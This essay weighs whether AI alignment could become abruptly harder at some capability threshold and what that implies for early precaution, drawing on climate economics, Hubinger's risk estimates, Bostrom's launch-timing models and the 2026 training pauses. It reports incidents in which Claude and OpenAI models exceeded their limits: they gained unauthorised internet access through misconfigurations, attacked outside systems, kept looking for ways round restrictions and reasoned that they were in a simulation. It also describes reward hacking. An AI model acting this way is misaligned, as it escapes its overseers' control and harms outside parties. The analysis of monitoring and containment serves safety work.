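Good results lead an observer to think a sudden jump in difficulty is more likely, because they are evidence against a gradual increase. They would not reassure Soares, because they would look the same whether a jump was coming without warning or no jump was coming. Growing failures are bad news about alignment in general, but they make a disaster without warning less likely.

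The critics' best answer is to challenge the starting odds. If a jump without warning requires earlier systems to behave almost perfectly for years, by coincidence or design, the observer should give it an initial probability much lower than a third. The results would still not change the ratio between the probabilities of the first and third views. As with the climate priors, the observer's conclusion depends largely on a judgement made beforehand.

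### Why good behaviour today may not settle it

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned", but explains in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) why he is still very worried. He uses a scale of difficulty by his colleague Chris Olah, which runs from the steam engine through the Apollo programme to P versus NP, an unsolved problem in mathematics. If alignment only requires training away faults that tests easily detect, it belongs near the steam engine. Hubinger thinks it could still be as hard as Apollo, and that little of the evidence so far rules this out.

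He gives two reasons. People can still read what models do and judge whether it is acceptable, but they won't be able to judge the work of systems much more capable than themselves. And developers need models to behave well for the right reasons, so that good behaviour carries over to situations nobody can check.

Developers have already encountered an easy version of the second problem. A model that learns in training to earn high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking, can go on to misbehave in ways unrelated to the original tasks. Narrow training clearly had unexpectedly broad effects here, but the misbehaviour was easy to detect, so developers had a warning and a chance to find partial remedies. This case supports the idea that alignment can fail in surprising ways, but not that it fails without warning.

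Hubinger estimated in early 2024 how likely each of three routes was to cause a catastrophic problem, and he looked at them again in late 2025.

| Route to misalignment | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a misaligned model by itself | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Further training brings out a misaligned character that the model can already imitate | 10–15% | Developers have met only the easy version |
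| Training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, creates a system with its own long-term goals | 20–25% | Still the most concerning, and barely met so far |

These are one person's judgements, and he gives no new figures for the last two routes. The estimate that fell is for a route he had thought unlikely from the start. The scenario that would worry him most depends on what developers train models to do as well as on how capable the models are. Such a threshold might come when companies start training models heavily on long-term tasks, whatever their general capability.

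He also suggests how alignment could get harder without any jump in capabilities. A model can imitate an AI from fiction or its own best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave. Weak models do the second badly, so training selects against it. As models improve, the same training may start to favour it, and misaligned versions of such a character would be harder to recognise than a villain from a story.

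To make up for the lack of warning, Hubinger wants researchers to build models with deliberate, known faults that resemble the hard problems, then test whether their methods detect and correct those faults. In the terms of the climate models, the results are outside information, because researchers get them without first building a dangerous system. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that applying the results to real cases still relies on an untested theory.

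Other estimates fall in a similar range. *How hard a problem is alignment* compares effort in person-years and concludes that alignment is harder than the steam engine but probably easier than Apollo, and that perhaps 10% to 20% of the work is done. Its author acknowledges that this is a guess.

### What automated alignment research can show

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on whether AI systems can do some of this work themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten faults, including deception, making up unsupported claims and agreeing with users who are wrong. For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising training methods, testing them on a small open model and improving on the results. The models had about two to seven billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted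 during training.

They measured progress as

share of the gap closed = (score after training − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score).

A model that improves from 40% to 91% on a test has closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed, which is zero if a method fails to improve the score on even one test. Methods that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

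For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers. The comparison is uneven because the humans could not revise their one-off ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

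The result supports Christiano's expectation that AI systems will speed up alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher. The methods also carried over to larger models, which is some evidence against the claim that methods stop working. But a model 4.7 times larger than a small one is far from the most capable systems, and further still from a superintelligence.

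Chen and colleagues picked these faults partly because public tests can measure them, and they contrast these faults with problems that have no reliable test. A sudden jump in difficulty would matter most for those problems. The paper also reports that alignment carried over when the tests were varied enough, but agents that improved a model on only one test did not find a method that generalised. According to the argument about Before and After, no collection of tests, however varied, can include the situation that matters most.

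### Failures that testing did not predict

More troublingly, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in four incidents. These happened during tests of hacking skills, run without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic published an assessment of the models' behaviour in 2026.

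Anthropic concludes that its testing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It identifies two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness in pursuing a task. Milder forms of both had appeared in earlier tests. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, and it does not regard the incidents as a new kind of misalignment.

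The incidents fit the prediction that failures grow more severe before they become catastrophic. But they also show that a company can see milder examples first and still not foresee a serious one. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models repeatedly said they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it decided that this reasoning was part of the problem. Warnings help only if developers interpret them correctly, and Anthropic's first interpretation was too generous.

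When Anthropic recreated the most serious incident in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautions that simulated behaviour may not predict real-world behaviour. Biased reasoning has also generally declined across the company's models, though Mythos 5 did worse than the trend would suggest. In experiments, more alignment training reduced biased reasoning.

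This improvement is evidence that developers can learn from one generation and apply the lesson to the next, but we can learn little from it about a threshold that no model has reached. The incidents also suggest that models can surprise developers without crossing a threshold. Anthropic had never tested its models in a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no legitimate solution, so it did not know how they would behave in one. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with access to Anthropic's staff and to records from outside the period in which they occurred.

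## Whether the case for earlier precaution applies to AI

If alignment becomes suddenly harder at some level of capability, AI developers might have a reason to slow down before anyone knows where that level is. The climate version of this argument works only if useful information arrives before the threshold is crossed, early restraint keeps it possible to stop, and late restraint is expensive. It also relies on less obvious assumptions about the climate, such as that warming can be measured on a single scale and that a temperature the world has reached safely stays safe. Only some of these conditions hold for AI.

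### Capability has no thermometer

AI capability is harder to measure consistently than temperature because it is a collection of skills that improve at different rates. Nobody knows which mixture of those skills would make alignment harder.

This weakens learning by safe passage. On a single scale, a system that behaves well at level 8 rules out a threshold anywhere below 8. But alignment might fail only in systems that can both deceive people well and work alone for weeks. One company could safely build a system that deceives well but works alone for only an hour, and another could safely build one that works alone for weeks but deceives poorly. Neither result would rule out a failure in a system with both abilities.

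OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a shared measure called perplexity, which describes how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as one choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Perplexity could also miss the change that most worries Hubinger, because training on long real-world tasks might barely affect how well a model predicts text.

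Temperature isn't a perfect scale either, since the danger can also depend on how long a given temperature lasts, as in Ritchie and colleagues' model of the Atlantic. A planner only needs a scale that usually ranks dangerous systems above safe ones. Perplexity or task length might provide such a scale within one company that keeps its methods roughly constant, but either would be much less reliable after a design change.

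### Research can move the threshold

Climate research can locate Greenland's threshold but can't raise it. Alignment research might make a level of capability safe that was dangerous before.

Suppose the most capable AI system developers can control is at either level 4 or level 8, with even odds, and research raises that limit by one level a year. A company that builds a level 6 system today has a 50% chance of losing control of it. If the company waits two years, the limit will be 6 or 10, so the system will be safe even if the company never learns which case was true.

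This reason for restraint is separate from the anticipation effect, because it would apply even to a developer who never expected to learn where the limit was. It also means that the prospect of better alignment methods is a reason to postpone the risk, whereas the prospect of cheaper clean energy leads a climate planner to postpone some of the precaution.

The benefit of waiting depends on research progressing while capability stands still. If researchers can study the hard problems only in more capable systems, a long wait achieves little. The safe level of capability can also fall, because a new training method might produce systems that are harder to align at the same capability. A safe record with one generation of systems may therefore not carry over to systems trained differently, even if they are no more capable.

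### Whether a crossing could be undone

The strongest reason to treat a crossing as irreversible is that a sufficiently capable system could prevent its developers from correcting it. Even Christiano accepts that this could happen. Theft is a less dramatic route, since a developer can't recall a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) once someone has copied them.

Most AI failures so far have been easier to repair than the loss of an ice sheet, because developers can switch off a system, restore an earlier version or train it again. Johari and Schmit's newsletter problem shows that experimenting can be worthwhile when mistakes are survivable. Caution is most valuable against failures that would leave nobody able to correct the system, but developers may not know in advance whether the next failure will be one of these.

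### Whether a level stays safe

A trained model doesn't change unless someone modifies it. If it has behaved well in many different situations, another thousand tasks may add little risk, and most of the danger would come from building a more capable one. That would make AI a step risk, like an unknown temperature threshold.

But people keep finding new uses for a model, and each use is another chance for something to go wrong. If a system causes a disaster on average once in a million tasks, the chance of at least one disaster in a million tasks is 63%, even if its capability never changes. People may also get more out of the same model by giving it better tools. Part of the danger is therefore a state risk, which a freeze on capability would not remove.

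Unlike the yearly odds of tipping in DSICE, this risk can fall while the level is held constant, because developers can improve their safeguards. But a pause can also create danger later. Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that hardware and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so capability could jump when it ends, and the world would have had no chance to adapt to the levels in between.

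### Noticing a crossing

Safe passage is informative only if someone would notice a failure, and in 2026 OpenAI discovered many incidents after the fact. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI then began a broad review of its models' activity. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before such a review, a developer might have mistaken a lack of known incidents for evidence of safety.

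This resembles what Liski and Salanié call the legacy of the past, the chance that a crossing has already happened but its consequences have yet to appear. Computers can record what an AI system does, so AI developers may be able to lower that chance within weeks through an audit that finds no crossing, while a climate planner may have to wait decades for similar reassurance.

Detecting problems quickly costs money. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Detection can also fail. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting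 its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Monitoring what a system does may also reveal little if the system behaves well only because it lacks an opportunity to do otherwise.

### What weaker systems reveal

In the climate argument, the planner needs information that doesn't come from crossing new levels. AI researchers can get some by testing alignment methods on small models, as Chen and colleagues did. This gives them better information than climate researchers can get about an ice sheet, because nobody can build a small copy and deliberately tip it.

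Small models may still lack the behaviour that matters. OpenAI reported in July that earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, whereas a newer one often kept looking for a way round it. Tests of the earlier models would have been a poor guide to how the newer one behaved.

Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then examine it directly and use its abilities in their work. He predicts an initial burst of progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, several years of moderate progress, and slow gains after that. If he is right, much of the useful information will arrive very late.

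Whether the information arrives too late depends on what counts as crossing the threshold. If the danger begins when a company releases a system, researchers can study the finished system before release and learn about the danger in time. If the danger begins during training or internal testing, the system Bostrom wants to study is already past the threshold. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened before or outside normal release, so developers can't assume that a finished but unreleased system is safe.

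### Stopping quickly and stopping together

Inertia is a large part of the case for early emissions cuts, but a company can stop training an AI model within days, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. In Lorenz's model, a planner who can change course quickly can wait longer for information, which suggests that an AI developer should keep training until a warning comes and then stop.

Laws, inspections and international agreements take much longer to put in place than a company's decision to stop. Suppose alignment becomes much harder for systems that can do tasks four times as long as today's. At the pace METR has measured, AI would reach that point in about a year. A company that could stop overnight might wait nearly the whole year for evidence. A government that needed two years to pass and enforce a limit would already be too late, but halving the pace of progress would give it enough time. The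 case for acting early is therefore stronger for building the means to stop AI development than for stopping it now.

Competition makes a unilateral stop to AI development less useful than a unilateral emissions cut. Warming depends on the sum of everyone's emissions, so a country that emits less makes the world slightly cooler whatever others do. But the AI frontier depends only on the company furthest ahead. If that company leads by three months, a six-week pause can delay the frontier by six weeks, but a six-month pause delays it by only three months, because the next company then overtakes it.

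These leads are short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A delay longer than the lead needs cooperation, and in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down might also break competition law, according to UA.News.

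Safety work is still worth doing when a company's lead is short, because a company that stays ahead can use its lead to take precautions. But it should plan them knowing that it can't choose when the world reaches a given level.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a technology that raises growth in many sectors but might cause a disaster. In the model, society learns about this danger over time, and the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually and usually to speed up later. If the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's productivity, faster potential growth can even be a reason to adopt more slowly.

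In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) summarises their result as showing that delay can be optimal when the costs are partly irreversible. The logic is close to Arrow and Fisher's, but the danger is more like a state risk than a threshold, since it unfolds over time rather than at a particular level of capability.

Joshua Gans's *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025) shows that the case for earlier precaution with AI depends on how society learns about its harms. If harms come to light only through use, faster adoption is generally better, because society finds them sooner and can respond. The case for faster adoption is stronger when society can also reverse it.

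Suppose that widespread use of an AI system has a 50% chance of exposing a hidden fault within a year. With a tenth as much use, the chance is about 7% a year, and it takes ten years to reach 50%. A cautious rollout would leave the fault undiscovered for longer, but it would also expose fewer people to it. Whether caution is better depends on how bad the fault is and whether anyone can repair the damage.

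Gans's argument applies well to faults such as biased advice or made-up facts. Their danger also builds up with use, which makes it closer to a state risk. The argument is much weaker for a threshold whose crossing would kill everyone or be irreversible, because learning where it lies would mean crossing it. The disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman is therefore partly about which harms matter most. A government could reasonably encourage wide use of existing systems while restraining the development of more capable ones.

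### How long to run a dangerous technology

Jones asks how long to use an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a constant chance, δ, of causing human extinction in each year of use. Stopping ends the risk and keeps the gains. It pays to continue as long as

δ × v < g,

where g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones takes v to be about 6 in the United States today. With a 1% risk, another year of AI costs 6% of a year's consumption and brings a gain of 10%. With a 2% risk, it costs 12%, so the AI should stop at once.

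As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, so v, the value of life relative to consumption, rises. At a 1% risk, the AI should therefore stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| Yearly extinction risk | γ | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
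| 1% | 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1% | 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 1% | 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |
| 2% | 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Jones calls the yearly risks "completely made up", and the results are useful mainly for how sharply they change. He describes a state risk, which lasts as long as the AI runs. But the AI is also the only source of growth, so the danger ends when growth does. The calculations would be the same if there were a hidden threshold that each further year of progress was equally likely to cross, as with the exponential prior discussed earlier.

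Jones's planner knows δ, the yearly risk, and never learns anything new, but adding learning to the model can produce an anticipation effect. Suppose that γ is 1 and that δ is either 1% or 2%, with even odds. A planner who will never find out which should use the AI for about seven and a half years and accept a total risk of about 11%. If the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, and research that doesn't require running the AI will reveal the true risk within about 23 years, it is better to wait for the result before starting.

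Expecting to learn therefore makes this planner more cautious today, because the information arrives whether or not the AI is run and the only downside of waiting is delayed growth. If the planner could learn only by running the AI, waiting would yield no information.

*'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs* adds to Jones's model the possibility that pausing makes AI safer. A 2025 correction to its code showed that some pauses are worthwhile. Jones is otherwise cautious, but he finds that planners may accept much higher risks if AI also extends people's lives, since they are then weighing lives against lives.

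### When to launch a superintelligence

Bostrom bases his 2026 paper on that exception. He compares launching a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a fatal illness. The launch is a step risk, because it either goes well or kills everyone. Waiting carries a state risk, because people go on dying of disease and old age. This state risk is a reason to go ahead with the launch, whereas in DSICE state risk is a reason to move away from danger.

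He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to about 1,400. Launching now would then raise life expectancy unless the chance of catastrophe exceeded 97%. If the gain were only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The comparison changes when delay makes the launch safer. A year's wait costs about 2.5% of the chance of a good outcome, because roughly one person in 40 dies first. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 50% today and safety research reduces it by a constant percentage each year. A simplified version of Bostrom's model, with his life expectancies and no discounting, gives these results:

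| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The best delay is longest when research progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, waiting gains little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his calculations. For many settings, he recommends building the system quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, to benefit from the early burst of safety research.

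These results are based only on the interests of people alive today. If the survival of future generations also mattered, ordinary deaths would be a much smaller reason to hurry, and the main danger of waiting would be some other extinction event. If the risk of such an event were 0.1% a year, the best delay in the third row would be about 38 years instead of 9.4. The choice of whose lives to count can therefore matter more than the rate of research. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger ones. A company may therefore be willing to launch before humanity should want it to.

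Bostrom set aside an analysis based on minimising extinction risk, and he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

One of Bostrom's models includes learning. The planner doesn't know how dangerous the finished system is, and gives equal probability to seven values between 1% and 99%. The system is tested as safety work progresses, and a system whose true risk is 20% fails a test 20% of the time. Before any test, the planner's estimate of the risk is 50%, the average of the seven values. An immediate test would lower the estimate to about 20% if the system passed and raise it to about 80% if it failed.

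Bostrom compares planners who have these tests with planners who don't, starting both with the same beliefs, which is necessary for studying the anticipation effect. With tests, the planner launches earlier after repeated passes and later after repeated failures, and the expected outcome improves. However, this improvement combines the benefits of reacting to a test and preparing for one. It shows that a fixed launch date is a poor plan when evidence is coming, but not that expecting evidence justifies more caution now. The tests also don't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, because systems of either kind usually pass.

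### What the pauses of 2026 were for

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause followed the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. OpenAI defined that level itself, unlike a hidden point at which alignment fails, so the question was whether Astra had reached it. The company said its standards for monitoring, alignment and security must stay ahead of the growing risks.

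OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, while it tested its safeguards and gathered "more evidence of alignment" from smaller runs. This pause is the closest of OpenAI's to the climate argument, because the company delayed a step to get information from less risky ones. The smaller runs could show whether known faults were becoming rarer, but whether they could reveal a threshold depends on how closely the large run would resemble them. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*, so the wait lasted only weeks. In September, OpenAI wrote that it can't assume safety research will keep pace, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

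Later that month, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI fixed before resuming on 1 October. The company learned how strong its containment was, but little about whether a more capable model would be harder to align. Better containment is still valuable because it lets a developer handle more capable models.

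Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Such a pause can help a company find out which tasks and settings encourage bad behaviour. But those settings could be harmful at many levels of capability, so the company would learn little from the pause about where a threshold lies.

### Slower steps since October

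In November, Anthropic delayed its next model, although no incident had prompted it to. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company would not begin pre-training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data, until at least January. Amodei, the CEO, wrote that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. The company moved dozens of engineers to safety work and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued.

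This was precaution in advance, but its main purpose was to raise the level that Anthropic can handle safely. The company plans to extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, so the length of the wait depends on evidence, as in Bostrom's model with tests.

Amodei has argued more broadly for slowing AI enough for safety to keep up. The value of an extra year or two depends on what researchers would do with it. By Bostrom's measure, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by about two percentage points. If future generations were counted, a much smaller reduction would be enough. But if rivals continued at full speed, the world might not get the extra year. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the delay, reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18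 November.

Amodei's proposed waiting periods come closer to the climate argument. Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a new model that advances the frontier help develop the next one, except in safety work. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. The delay would give people time to study each model before it speeds up work on the next, much as Diekert and colleagues' planner might take smaller steps to leave time for a warning. Its value depends on how quickly a model's faults show up. Two weeks is enough to repeat known tests, but OpenAI took months to review its agents' past activity.

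OpenAI's November statement proposes limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and says these could rise as safeguards improve. Before each new level, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, starting with whether they can reliably monitor what a model does. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company cited the competitive cost of its September pause as a reason for common standards. Someone would have to decide when the safeguards are good enough, even though such limits don't require knowing where alignment becomes harder. According to UA.News, OpenAI hasn't specified what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.
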